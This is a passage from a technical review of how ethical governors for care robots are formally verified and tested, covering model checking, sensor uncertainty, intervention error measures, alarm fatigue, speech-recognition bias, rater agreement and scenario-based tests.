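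The weaker property held for both people. Yet when the team exported the model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities, they found that the first person never fell but the second fell with a probability of 0.71875. The robot's first move always took it to the far corner, from which it had no safe path to the second person whenever both people were in danger. These falls did not violate the property because it requires a rescue only when a safe path exists.

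Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: a fall or a collision, for the human or the robot. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possibilities per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for the four actions together, and AJPF explored them all. It proved that the engine selects an action that it predicts will put a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. This result holds for any room, but it covers only predicted outcomes. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a person will stop short of the hole, the engine can choose badly and still satisfy the property.

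### A verified governor on physical robots

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues verified a governor that also ran on a real robot, which they believed no one had done before. The governor uses logical rules to test stored beliefs and choose the best available plan. If every plan would let a human come too close to danger, it requests new ones. The rules follow Asimov's three laws in order of priority: protect humans, obey them, protect the robot. The team chose these laws as a familiar test case and does not recommend them as a code of ethics.

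A governed Nao robot shared a small arena with a second Nao that played the part of a human. In five demonstrations, the governed robot did what the rules required. In one, it set aside an order from the "human", blocked that robot's path to a dangerous object, and then carried out the order. Bremner and colleagues report one representative trial of each demonstration, so the results show that the system works but not how often it fails.

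For the proof, AJPF gave the governor every combination of answers to questions such as "which plan keeps the human further from danger?" The team checked one property for each law.

| Plans to choose from | Assumptions about the comparisons | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | None | Search not completed | Stopped after a week |
| 3 | Comparisons are consistent | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

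Adding one plan made the search more than 1,400 times larger, even with assumptions that shrank it. Without those assumptions, the checker had to include impossible cases, such as plan A being safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. A loop like this has no best plan, so the governor selects nothing, and the property "the governor eventually selects a plan" failed until the team ruled such loops out.

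In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues argue informally that real distances and times never form loops. They also assume that no two plans have exactly the same value. Under the rules as written, if two plans tied on every criterion, the robot would select no plan. The team left this problem for later work.

Another gap is that the search covered only three plans. Bremner and colleagues say three is enough because the governor generates three new plans when it needs them. In the rescue demonstrations, however, the governor compared those three with two from the robot's ordinary controller, making five. The result probably extends to five, since the rules compare plans in pairs, but the search did not test this.

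### A fall while the robot is fetching ingredients

These two studies did not involve deadlines, which are very important in care. Calinescu and colleagues give an example from the ALMI home-care robot, in which the engineers of one candidate design have accidentally let the robot's current task take priority over an emergency. The design is a RoboChart model, a diagram that shows the control software's states, the events that make it change state, and its time limits. Software translates the diagram into tock-CSP, and the model checker FDR checks it against a rule.

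Rule R3 requires a call to emergency support within four minutes of a fall if the user assents. The checker found a violation and returned a trace, an ordered list of events and time units. The trace begins with a meal reminder. The robot then starts fetching ingredients, and the user falls.

| Minutes after the fall | What happens in the trace |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robot registers the person on the floor but continues fetching |
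| 3 | The robot abandons fetching |
| 4 | R3's deadline passes |
| 5 | The robot records that the user assents, and calls support |

Five time units pass, but the rule allows only four. The revised rule, R3′, sets the same limit for a user who assents, so the design would break it too. Logical analysis of the rules could not have revealed this fault, because the rules are consistent and the delay comes from the design.

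The trace also helps the engineers repair the design. If the robot dropped its task at once and the remaining steps still took two minutes, it would call at minute 2, well within R3's limit. But the robot has only two minutes to call after a smoke alarm, so the same delay would leave no margin. The engineers would need to check the new design against every rule, including those the old one satisfied.

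*Toolkit for specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes software that automates these checks. An engineer lists the rules alongside the RoboChart model, and the software reports whether the design passes each one. The paper demonstrates the software on an ALMI model with three rules.

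### Conformance when a rule depends on perception

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, give the formal definition of conformance behind these checks. Let E be the set of events that a rule names. A design conforms to the rule if, for every trace *t* that the design can produce, the rule permits a trace *u* such that:

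- *t* and *u* are identical once all events outside E are removed, and
- at each remaining event, every reading that the rule uses has the same value in *t* and *u*.

In the ALMI example, removing the other events takes out the meal reminder and the fetching, leaving a fall, five time units and a call. R3 does not allow this trace when the user assents, so the design does not conform.

The condition on readings deals with perception. Calinescu and colleagues explain that standard definitions of conformance don't separate what a robot does to carry out its task from what it does to perceive its surroundings. For instance, a robot following a rule that applies above a certain temperature doesn't necessarily need a thermometer, because it could get the temperature from another device. The condition therefore allows the design to take extra readings, and in any order, as long as the values match.

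Getir Yaman and colleagues treat every reading as the answer to a query that is always immediately available. This works well for a thermometer but less well for assent, because a robot has to ask whether someone on the floor wants help, wait and recognise the reply, and there may be no reply. Formally, the rule takes the reading as soon as the fall occurs, but the robot in the ALMI trace records it five minutes later. Conformance also doesn't require the reading to be true. A robot that mistakes "no" for "yes" conforms if it then does what the rule requires for "yes".

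Getir Yaman and colleagues also checked a dressing robot against five rules, and it broke one. Its design required the robot to reach support within a minute of a fall. But after someone abandons an attempt at dressing, one of the rules makes the robot wait up to two minutes for the user to agree to try again, and blocks the call to support in the meantime. In the counterexample, the user falls, the robot starts to call support, and someone then abandons the dressing, so the robot has to complete the call while a rule forbids it.

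A domain expert judged the one-minute deadline too strict, and the team concluded that the design should relax it. That repair is questionable because the rule about falls in the published table has its own one-minute limit, so a slower call could break that rule instead. If falls were exempt from the waiting period, a rule about dressing would not delay help to someone on the floor.

### From a proof to a safe robot: the code

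A proof about a model supports a claim about a robot only if the model matches the robot's code. Bremner and colleagues wrote their governor in Python, but AJPF works on Java, so they built software to translate the reasoning part into Java. Because Python has no official formal definition of what its programs do, the team had to supply one for the governor and restrict the code its rules could contain. If the translation contains an error, the proof might not apply to the robot.

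Some checkers avoid this problem by searching the program that will actually run. AJPF can do this for Java, but it handles fewer states as a result. Bremner and colleagues point out that they accepted this limit without the benefit of checking the real program, because they checked a translation. They recommend building a checker that works directly on Python.

Engineers can also work in the opposite direction and generate the code from a verified model. According to Calinescu and colleagues, existing tools can turn a verified RoboChart model into code for simulation or deployment. This removes hand-coding errors, but engineers then have to trust the generator and any code it does not produce. In the dressing robot's model, for example, calling support is an operation of the underlying platform, and the model includes only a deadline for completing it. Even correct control code can't ensure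 that the call goes through by then if the line is busy.

### The sensors

Bremner and colleagues aim to prove that a robot acts for the right reasons, given its information. They accept that nobody can prove it always does the right thing in an unpredictable world. Their approach is consistent with Dennis and Fisher's recommendation to separate reasoning from evidence.

Probabilistic checking can account for how often that information is wrong. In a hypothetical example, the ALMI robot detects 95% of falls and recognises assent in 90% of the people who give it, and the two kinds of error are independent. R3′ then requires a call for 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of people who fall, can respond and want help. For the other 14.5%, the robot could do nothing and still comply with the rule, because it has either missed the fall or recorded a refusal.

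The reliability of such calculations depends on the model and the figures in it. PRISM's results for the grid model imply that the robot always saved at least one person and saved both about 28% of the time. In the earlier experiments with physical robots, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, on which the robot could reach any square in one step, and partly to differences in how the "humans" moved.

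The rule language does not yet handle uncertainty. In 2024, Getir Yaman and colleagues planned to let rules specify different responses at different levels of certainty, and their 2025 paper also lists probabilities as future work. With this extension, a rule could require the robot to ask again when it is unsure whether it heard a refusal.

### The environment

A model of the environment can leave out something that matters. Bremner and colleagues first tried to avoid this by letting the environment do anything, but the search became too large and produced counterexamples that could not occur in reality. They solved both problems by adding assumptions about the environment, but warn that nothing guarantees such assumptions are correct.

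The governor's own simulation also assumes that a human will walk in a straight line towards an object, unaware of any danger. A patient who stops halfway or turns back would not match this prediction. Even in the laboratory, the robot misjudged travel times and in some demonstrations reached the other robot from the side instead of meeting it head-on. It still succeeded because it revised its plan about once a second.

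One response is to monitor the assumptions while the robot is running. Bremner and colleagues describe a method in which engineers write the assumptions down once, and software uses them to produce both the environment for the model checker and a monitor for the deployed robot. If the monitor detects a violation, the robot is operating outside the conditions that the proof covers, and designers have to decide what it should do then. A robot that filters its own movements might safely stop, but a care robot that stops when someone has fallen fails to intervene, so it would need a fallback, such as alerting staff. The monitor also depends on sensors, so it may miss the same things the governor misses.

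Getir Yaman and colleagues list run-time verification as a longer-term goal, because engineers can't fully verify a robot in advance if it continues to learn. Calinescu and colleagues propose enforcing the rules with run-time guardrails, which developers could update without fully retraining the robot. However, updating a guardrail changes the design, so the earlier proof may no longer apply. Calinescu and colleagues also suggest detailed simulations of the robot and its surroundings, but say that researchers still have to work out how to link these formally to the rules.

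### The properties

A checker can also prove the wrong property, and the formulas printed in Bremner and colleagues' paper show how easily this could happen. In words, their property for the first law is that the governor never selects a plan that puts the human in significant danger when the alternative is safer. The printed formula swaps the two plans, so by the paper's own definitions of its symbols, it states that the selected plan is never the safer one. This must be a misprint, because the checker would have rejected that formula.

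The formula for the third law, which concerns the robot's own safety, has a less obvious error. It swaps danger to the robot and danger to the human, so it applies only when the governor has selected the plan that is worse for the human. A correct governor never does this, so a checker would pass the formula without testing anything about the third law. Engineers can guard against such empty results by also having the checker search for a run that meets the formula's condition, because the proof tells them nothing about the law if no such run exists.

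A correctly written property may still be the wrong one for patients. The main property proved for the consequence engine is comparative. It allows any harm to a human that every other available action would also cause, so a robot with only poor options can satisfy it every time. R3 sets an absolute limit of four minutes. The checker can establish whether a design meets that limit, but clinicians have to judge whether four minutes is soon enough for someone who has fallen.

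## How to measure whether an intervention was appropriate

Suppose a patient raises his voice during medication sorting, and ten seconds later the robot turns to him and says, "Let's calm down now." The governor has followed its yelling rule, but the intervention may have been unnecessary or too late, a gesture may have worked better than a sentence, or the sentence may have shamed the patient in front of his caregiver. If a tester records only "appropriate" or "inappropriate", engineers can't tell which of these problems occurred, so testers can score five parts of the intervention separately.

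| Part | Example of an error | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to intervene | The robot tries to calm a patient who is calling to someone in the next room | Sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value, needless interventions per hour |
| When | The robot speaks after the caregiver has already settled the matter | Delay |
| By what means | The robot speaks aloud when a turn of the head would have been enough | Share of interventions whose means the raters accept |
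| With what force | The robot tells the patient to stop when a gentle question would have been enough | Escalation error |
| With what effect | The patient stops shouting but feels humiliated | The patient's own report, compared with similar moments without an intervention |

The effect of an intervention is the hardest part to score, because a patient who stops shouting afterward might have stopped anyway. Shim and Arkin's governor evaluates its interventions by checking whether the violation continues. This test would count an intervention as successful if it humiliated the patient into silence, until the silence triggered the rule against being too quiet.

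### When to leave two people alone

*A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2018) offers a partial standard for whether to intervene. The robot should act only when the patient's dignity is threatened, and otherwise let the relationship develop naturally. The robot can select "do nothing" as an output.

The model converts sensor readings from a short time window into signs such as a raised voice or an averted gaze, then uses these signs to determine which of six problem states are present. The last two rows of this table each cover two states, one for the caregiver's warmth and one for the patient's distress.

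| Problem | Typical signs | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Insensitive caregiver | Looks away or raises her voice | Encourage empathy |
| Very negative patient | Says little, or glares at the caregiver | Lift the patient's spirits |
| Unclear expression of warmth or distress | Cues that conflict, or no cues at all | Encourage the person to reflect |
| No response to the other's warmth or distress | The patient rejects kindness, or the caregiver ignores distress | Reduce the mismatch |

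The relationship is "acceptable" when the caregiver is attentive and encouraging, the patient is not overly negative, both express themselves accurately, and each responds to the other. This standard covers the caregiver's conduct, which five of the six rules in the 2015 governor do not address. It is also demanding, because two people who sort pills together in comfortable silence might not meet it.

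The third problem in the table is serious for the intended patients. Facial masking removes the cues the model uses, so the model could classify a contented patient with a still face as having "fully curtailed" expression. The robot would then keep prompting that patient to reflect on feelings he cannot show.

### Error measures when the need is rare

To calculate error rates, a tester can divide a recording into equal intervals and have people label each one by whether it needs an intervention. In a hypothetical example, a governor monitors 2,000 one-minute intervals, 20 of which need an intervention. It intervenes in 18 of those 20 and in 99 of the other 1,980.

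| Measure | Definition | Result in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Right interventions ÷ intervals that needed one | 18 ÷ 20 = 90% |
| Specificity | Intervals rightly left alone ÷ intervals that needed nothing | 1,881 ÷ 1,980 = 95% |
| Positive predictive value | Right interventions ÷ all interventions | 18 ÷ 117 = about 15% |
| Needless interventions per hour | Needless interventions ÷ hours observed | 99 ÷ 33.3 = about 3 |

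About 85% of this governor's interventions are needless, even though its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%. The base rate, or share of intervals that need an intervention, is only 1%, so a 5% error rate on the other 1,980 intervals produces far more needless interventions than needed ones. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a governor that never intervened would be right in 99% of intervals, compared with 95% for this one.

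The positive predictive value (PPV) follows from the other figures:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

On a set of staged scenes where half needed an intervention, the same governor would have a PPV of about 95%. The PPV from such a balanced set is therefore almost no guide to the PPV in a clinic. Testers should report sensitivity and specificity from the staged scenes, estimate how often interventions are needed in ordinary sessions, and use that base rate to recalculate the PPV.

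The sensitivity estimate here also rests on only 20 cases. With 18 successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70% to 97%, so a governor that misses almost a third of the real cases could produce this result. To narrow that interval, the tester needs more moments when someone should step in, because more hours of quiet recordings would not narrow it much.

The choice of interval also affects the score. If a patient shouts for three minutes and the robot speaks once, in the first minute, scoring each minute separately gives one correct intervention and two misses. Counting whole episodes makes more sense for measuring sensitivity, with needless interventions counted per hour of the time outside episodes.

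Delay is the time between when an intervention becomes warranted and when the robot acts. A missed intervention has no delay to measure, so a governor that misses all the difficult cases can look fast. Testers should report missed cases alongside the median and longest delays.

Escalation error is the gap between the force the robot used and the force the situation warranted. Measuring it requires an ordered scale, such as 0 for nothing, 1 for a gesture, 2 for a gentle question, 3 for a firm request and 4 for calling staff. A firm request where a gesture was enough scores 3 − 1 = +2. A gentle question where the situation warranted calling staff scores 2 − 4 = −2. These two errors average to zero, so testers have to report excessive and insufficient force separately.

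### Choosing the threshold

The table continues the invented example with a lower and a higher threshold for acting.

| Threshold | Missed interventions | Needless interventions | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 198 | 95% | 90% | 9% |
| Middle | 2 | 99 | 90% | 95% | 15% |
| High | 6 | 20 | 70% | 99% | 41% |

None of these is best in itself. The choice depends on how bad a missed intervention is compared with a needless one. Let *w* be the number of needless interventions that would together be as bad as one miss. The total harm is then

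harm = *w* × missed + needless.

| Value of *w* | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 208 | 119 | 80 | High |
| 50 | 248 | 199 | 320 | Middle |
| 500 | 698 | 1,099 | 3,020 | Low |

The high threshold is best when *w* is below about 20, and the low one when *w* is above 99. If a miss leaves a person lying on the floor and a needless intervention is a mild rebuke, *w* could easily be in the hundreds. If a miss means that a patient keeps grumbling loudly at his caregiver, *w* might be two or three. A single threshold can't suit both cases, so each rule needs its own threshold and weight.

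Intervening does less expected harm than waiting when the probability that someone needs help is above 1 ÷ (1 + *w*), where *w* is how many times more harmful it is to miss a needed intervention than to make an unneeded one. This threshold is 0.2% for *w* = 500 and 25% for *w* = 3. A governor can apply this rule only if its sensors supply a probability. Shim and Arkin's design uses true-or-false assertions instead, so its designers have to account for the trade-off when they set the thresholds for loudness and duration.

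Choosing the weight *w* is an ethical judgement about particular harms. Engineers often make this judgement unintentionally when they pick a threshold, and asking patients and clinicians for a weight at least makes it explicit. The tenth needless intervention in an hour may also do more harm than the first if people have stopped listening, but the formula assumes that each does the same harm.

### What false alarms do to hospital staff

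Hospital monitors are the best-studied case of machines that interrupt people needlessly. After many alarms that needed no action, staff tend to ignore alarms or answer them more slowly, which is called alarm fatigue. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every alarm for 461 adults in intensive care over 31 days. There were 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and found that 88.8% were false.

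Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. They called an alarm "valid" if it correctly identified the patient's physical state, and "actionable" if it also led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms for clinical conditions, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the general ward were not actionable. Heart-rate alarms in intensive care were valid 95.4% of the time but actionable only 1.0% of the time. The distinction also matters for a governor, because a robot could detect raised voices almost perfectly and still have no reason to speak.

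The team then measured how long nurses took to check on a patient when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room.

| Unit | Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Median response (minutes) | Time by which nurses had answered 75% (minutes) | Response time in the statistical model (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
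| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 |
| General ward | 0–29 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| General ward | 30–79 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
| General ward | 80 or more | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

On the ward, the median delay was shortest for alarms that followed the most earlier alarms, but a quarter of the alarms in that group had delays of almost an hour. Reporting only the median would have hidden these long delays.

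These results are consistent with alarm fatigue but don't prove it. The study was observational and too small to adjust for workload or severity of illness, so nurses with many alarms may simply have been busier. A later study by Bonafide's group suggests that nurses also distinguish between alarms. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), they responded in 1.2 minutes to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes to others.

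The effects on staff are less certain. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites earlier research in which 75% to 79% of intensive-care nurses had alarm-related stress and sleep disturbances. Kwon and Kim (2026), in *Alarm Fatigue and Nursing Performance Among Hospital Nurses in South Korea*, found that nurses with more alarm fatigue reported more stress and performed less well, but a survey at one point in time can't establish which came first. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, note that the field has no agreed definition of alarm fatigue, which makes studies hard to compare.

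None of these studies involved a robot that talks, and their numbers don't transfer directly. In the invented example, 85% of the governor's interventions are needless, close to the 87.1% in intensive care. But at three needless interventions an hour, the governor would make about six in two hours. That is well inside the lowest group in Bonafide and colleagues' study, so their data can't show whether six is too many.

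A robot may have less room for error than a monitor. A monitor's tone calls a nurse who may be elsewhere, but the robot interrupts the conversation it is supposed to help, and its needless interventions can be insulting. A patient can also switch the robot off, whereas a nurse has a professional duty to keep answering the monitor. On the other hand, people in the same room as the robot can see at once that a warning is mistaken, so a needless one takes less of their time.

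People may be slow to change how they respond to a system after a bad start. Harlem Hospital Center in New York reduced its alarms, but staff did not respond faster, according to MDedge's *Alarm reductions don't improve ICU response times* (2017). Afua Kunadu, who presented the findings, said it might take years to recondition clinicians. Voice systems seem to have a similar problem. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people who encounter errors early on use a system less, even if it later improves. These findings are a good reason to set thresholds in a silent trial, before the robot's interventions can annoy anyone.

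### Patients whom the average hides

Errors are rarely spread evenly across patients. Bonafide and colleagues recorded a median of 75 alarms per session, but one child's monitor produced 1,430 in five hours. They left that child out of the analysis. Drew and colleagues traced many false alarms to particular patients, such as those with pacemakers, because the software misread the shape of their heartbeats.

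The invented governor's 99 needless interventions could also be concentrated in a few patients. Suppose the recordings cover 20 patients for 100 minutes each. Seventeen patients might get three needless interventions each, while the other three get 16 each, or about one every six minutes. Specificity would still be 95% overall, but only 84% for those three.

If the rule is against being too quiet, the three would probably be people with soft voices. *Disorders of the Basal Ganglia and Cerebellum*, a review of speech symptoms, lists reduced loudness among the most widely reported features of the speech impairment typical of Parkinson's. In *Cognitive profile of patients with and without speech impairment in Parkinson's disease*, 118 of 150 patients had a speech disorder, nearly always mild, and weak intensity was one of the main changes. *Speech and Communication Changes Reported by People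 with Parkinson's Disease* (2017), a Swedish survey of 188 people with the disease, found that a weak voice was among the most common communication symptoms. The 118 include people with speech problems of all kinds, so the share whose voices are soft enough to trigger the rule is lower and depends on where the designers set the limit.

The rule's timer has the same bias as its volume limit. *Study: Parkinson's Patients Speak 60% Less Than Healthy Peers* (Parkinson's News Today) reports that people with Parkinson's talk less in daily life, and long silences may therefore be normal for them.

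One remedy is to compare each patient's voice with his usual voice. Shim and Arkin's yelling rule does this, using the first few minutes of the session as a baseline, but they specify no such baseline for quietness. They say that patients hold back especially when therapy begins, so if the quietness baseline came from those same minutes, a withdrawn patient's baseline would be low and the rule would treat his withdrawal as normal. A baseline from earlier, relaxed conversations would be safer.

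Soft speech also makes speech recognition worse, which affects the rule against foul language. Cohn and colleagues tested Whisper, a widely used recogniser, on 83 older adults reading commands to a voice assistant. The word error rate was about 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for those with normal cognition, and a speaker's loudness helped predict accuracy.

*Does Language Matter for Early Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech?* (Plantinga, Cordelle and colleagues, 2025) reports word error rates of 23.2% for patients and 14.5% for healthy controls who described a picture. Part of that gap may come from language, because the recogniser did much worse in French than in English and a larger share of the patients were native French speakers.

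Training on impaired speech greatly reduces recognition errors. In *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025), an off-the-shelf system got 17.09% of words wrong for people with Parkinson's, while the five best entries averaged 10.06%. But the best system's error rate per speaker averaged 9.61% with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so some patients must have had error rates far above the average.

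*Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) reports a character error rate of 4.76% on Parkinson's speech, compared with 8.00% for Whisper. Across all the conditions studied, the speakers for whom Whisper was least accurate still had a character error rate of 30.62% on new sentences after fine-tuning. Testing on familiar sentences overstated the system's accuracy. For new speakers, the error rate was 2.58% on sentences that had appeared in training and 6.42% on others. A governor has to work from unscripted speech, which is even harder to recognize. *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that, for people with severe speech impairment, the word error rate was 7.92% on commands to an assistant and 30.51% on spontaneous speech.

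Testers have to run the speech recogniser's output through the foul-language rule and count the needless interventions for each patient, because the word error rate doesn't measure them. Most misheard words are harmless, but a recogniser that mistakes one innocent word for an obscenity could trigger the rule whenever the patient says that word.

Nguyen and colleagues advise counting speakers instead of recordings and checking the hardest speakers separately, which applies well here. Ten thousand intervals from eight patients are evidence about only eight patients, and confidence intervals should reflect that sample size. Evaluators should report results by severity of speech impairment and facial masking, and list the worst-served patients individually.

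### When the raters disagree

All these measures need a test oracle, a source of the correct answer. For heart monitors, the oracle can often be based on a second physical signal. Drew and colleagues could call an alarm for a stopped heart false if the patient's arterial pressure had not dropped. Their four annotators reached 95% reliability with a written protocol, a ten-week course and weekly meetings. Bonafide and colleagues' research assistants matched a physician on about 97% of both actionable and nonactionable alarms. The physician was reviewing the assistants' assessments rather than labelling the alarms independently, which probably raised the agreement.

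No second signal can settle whether a remark was humiliating. Agreement will be lower, and for rare events the simplest statistic conceals this. In another invented example, two raters each mark 20 of 2,000 intervals as needing an intervention, but they pick the same interval only 10 times. They agree on those 10 and on the 1,970 that neither marked, which is 99% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

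κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.01² + 0.99² = 0.9802, so κ = (0.99 − 0.9802) ÷ 0.0198, or about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Each rater flagged only half of the cases the other flagged, so a governor that matched one rater exactly would have a sensitivity of 50% when scored against the other. Weighted kappa suits ordered scales such as force, and Krippendorff's alpha handles larger panels in which some raters skip items.

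Low agreement among raters can mean that their instructions were vague, in which case clearer ones will help, or that reasonable people differ. When reasonable people differ, a majority vote discards information because it treats a moment that six of ten raters would interrupt the same as one that all ten would. Testers can keep the full count instead. In the six-to-four case, the governor can agree with at most 60% of the raters, so it makes little sense to score either choice as a plain error. A sensible report would give error rates for the clear cases and separately describe what the governor does in the contested ones.

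The count should also record who gave each answer. If five patients say the robot should have stayed silent and five caregivers say it should have spoken, the total is five to five, just as it could be if the disagreement had nothing to do with group. But here the two groups want different things from the robot, and combining their answers would hide a conflict that the designers need to resolve.

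Different people are also qualified to judge different parts. Clinicians know whether a fall or a drug is dangerous, but only the patient knows whether a sentence was embarrassing. A caregiver who has just shouted is a poor judge of whether someone should have stepped in. Designers should decide whose answer counts for each part before they see the results, or they may be tempted to choose the panel that rates the governor most favorably.

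Pettinati and Arkin planned to test their model against labels from human coders, treating the labels as the truth. They would score it on precision (PPV) and recall (sensitivity). But even experienced caregivers misread masked faces, as Pettinati and Arkin explain, and coders watching a video may do the same. If so, a robot with perfect precision and recall would reproduce the coders' mistakes. To check for this, testers could have patients watch the recording and say what they felt at each moment, then compare their accounts with the coders' labels before using either to score the governor.

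## Tests in simulated scenarios

An ethical governor matters most in situations that are rare, and some of these are too dangerous to stage with a patient. Testers can't let a caregiver hand over the wrong drug on a real ward to see whether the robot gives a second warning, but in a simulation they can repeat this situation as often as they like and change one detail at a time. How much they learn depends on who chose the scenarios, where the expected answers came from and how much of the robot was running.

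### How to build a scenario test

The table sets out one hypothetical test of Shim and Arkin's governor during medication sorting.

| Step | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Lists ways in which the robot's action or silence could harm someone | The caregiver offers a drug on the patient's risk list and carries on after a warning |
| Conditions to vary | Chooses what changes between runs | Whether the caregiver stops, for how long the danger lasts, whether the patient is talking |
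| Simulator or mocked sensors | Generates the scene, or feeds the governor ready-made readings | The assertion that a known risk is present becomes true at second 10 and stays true |
| Test oracle | Fixes the right answer before the run | A spoken warning within 5 seconds, and another if the danger remains 10 seconds later |
| Coverage measure | Counts what the tests have reached | Runs in which the danger outlasts the first warning |

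This test targets the governor's history filter, which may bar the robot from repeating its only spoken safety warning.

In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) present one way to organise the hazard analysis. They examine a command on its own, then in its surroundings, then in light of the person the robot serves. At each level they look for physical harm, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's safe limits and hazards that the robot leaves behind, which gives 12 combinations to check. They adapted the categories from international safety standards for machinery and personal care robots. Anyone testing a governor that intervenes would have to add the harm of doing nothing, because there may be no command to analyse.

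Every hazardous scenario needs a harmless counterpart, because otherwise a governor that always intervened would get a perfect score. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, paired 270 harmful instructions to a hospital robot with 270 harmless ones of similar length and structure. To create the harmless versions, they replaced the harmful action with a useful one and ruled out simple negation, such as changing "ignore the alarm" to "do not ignore the alarm".

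The two researchers used a language model, GPT-5.4, as their oracle to judge each response against the American Medical Association's ethical principles, and checked 45 of its judgements by hand. One instruction in the harmful set tells the robot to increase the oxygen supply from a life-support machine immediately. This might be legitimate if it came from a nurse in an emergency, so the right answer depends on a detail the instruction leaves out.

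### Rules, combinations and clinical situations

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents nine SLEEC rules for a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes through diet and exercise in a rehabilitation centre. The rule set shows how much three measures of coverage can differ.

| Coverage of | What the tester counts | The rehabilitation robot |
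|---|---|---|
| Rules | Rules and exceptions that have decided an outcome at least once | 9 rules with 23 clauses |
| Combinations of conditions | Sets of values that have occurred together | More than 20 conditions, so over a million combinations |
| Clinical situations | Things that happen to these patients and appear in some scenario | No complete list exists |

Twenty true-or-false conditions have about a million combinations, but few faults depend on all 20 at once. Feng and colleagues found that each situational conflict in their nine systems depended on particular values of two or three measures. If each condition is true in a random half of the tests, any given set of values for three conditions appears in about one test in eight. A few hundred random tests will therefore almost certainly include every such set.

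Random tests are less likely to reach an exception at the end of a long rule. Suppose the tests choose equally among four times of day, and a clause applies only at one of them when four conditions are all true. One test in 4 × 2⁴ = 64 then reaches the clause, or about 12 in 750.

Neither figure measures how many of the situations that arise in clinical care the tests cover. Tests generated from a rule set vary only the conditions the rules mention. Such tests of Shim and Arkin's governor would exercise every rule but never include a caregiver who shouts at the patient.

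### SLEEC@run.time: nine rules and 750 tests

De Sanctis and colleagues built SLEEC@run.time, a system that enforces rules while the robot works. One component turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the user is not exercising". A second applies a formal model of the rules to those conditions and returns any obligations. A third translates the obligations into tasks that override the robot's current plan. Because the rules are in a separate model, staff could replace them without rewriting the robot's control software.

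Before testing the system, the team interviewed a convenience sample of four experts about the rules. All four were academics in computer science or related areas who had published on SLEEC methods. The experts considered whether each rule would reduce unethical behaviour and whether the team had linked it to the right principles. At the end, they could suggest missing rules.

The interviews changed the rule set. One expert proposed a rule for a patient who complains of tiredness during exercise, and another refined it. The second expert also suggested splitting two extra rules off the one about starting a session, to cover patients who want privacy in a room that is too warm. The experts disagreed about why the robot should withhold a patient's data unless the patient consents. Two thought the clause protected autonomy, but a third considered it a legal requirement, and the team adopted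 the third expert's view. The team revised the rules between interviews, so the four experts did not all assess the same version. None of them was recruited for knowledge of diabetes, rehabilitation or nursing.

The team then generated 750 tests, each with random values for the conditions in the rules. A test program on a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot 4, supplied those values in place of the robot's perception and recorded the tasks it received in return. The enforcement software ran on a workstation connected by Wi-Fi. In all 750 tests, the obligation matched the expected one.

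The robot received an obligation an average of 76.1 milliseconds after a simulated condition occurred, with a maximum delay of 104 milliseconds. Evaluating the formal model took an average of 1.68 milliseconds. These times exclude perception, such as the time the robot would need to recognise that a patient was in pain.

To see whether larger rule sets would slow the system down, the team generated 110 artificial sets, each with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 tests on each set. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it stayed below 300 milliseconds for about half of the sets, including some with around 300 clauses. Speed is therefore unlikely to be a problem for a care robot with a few dozen rules.

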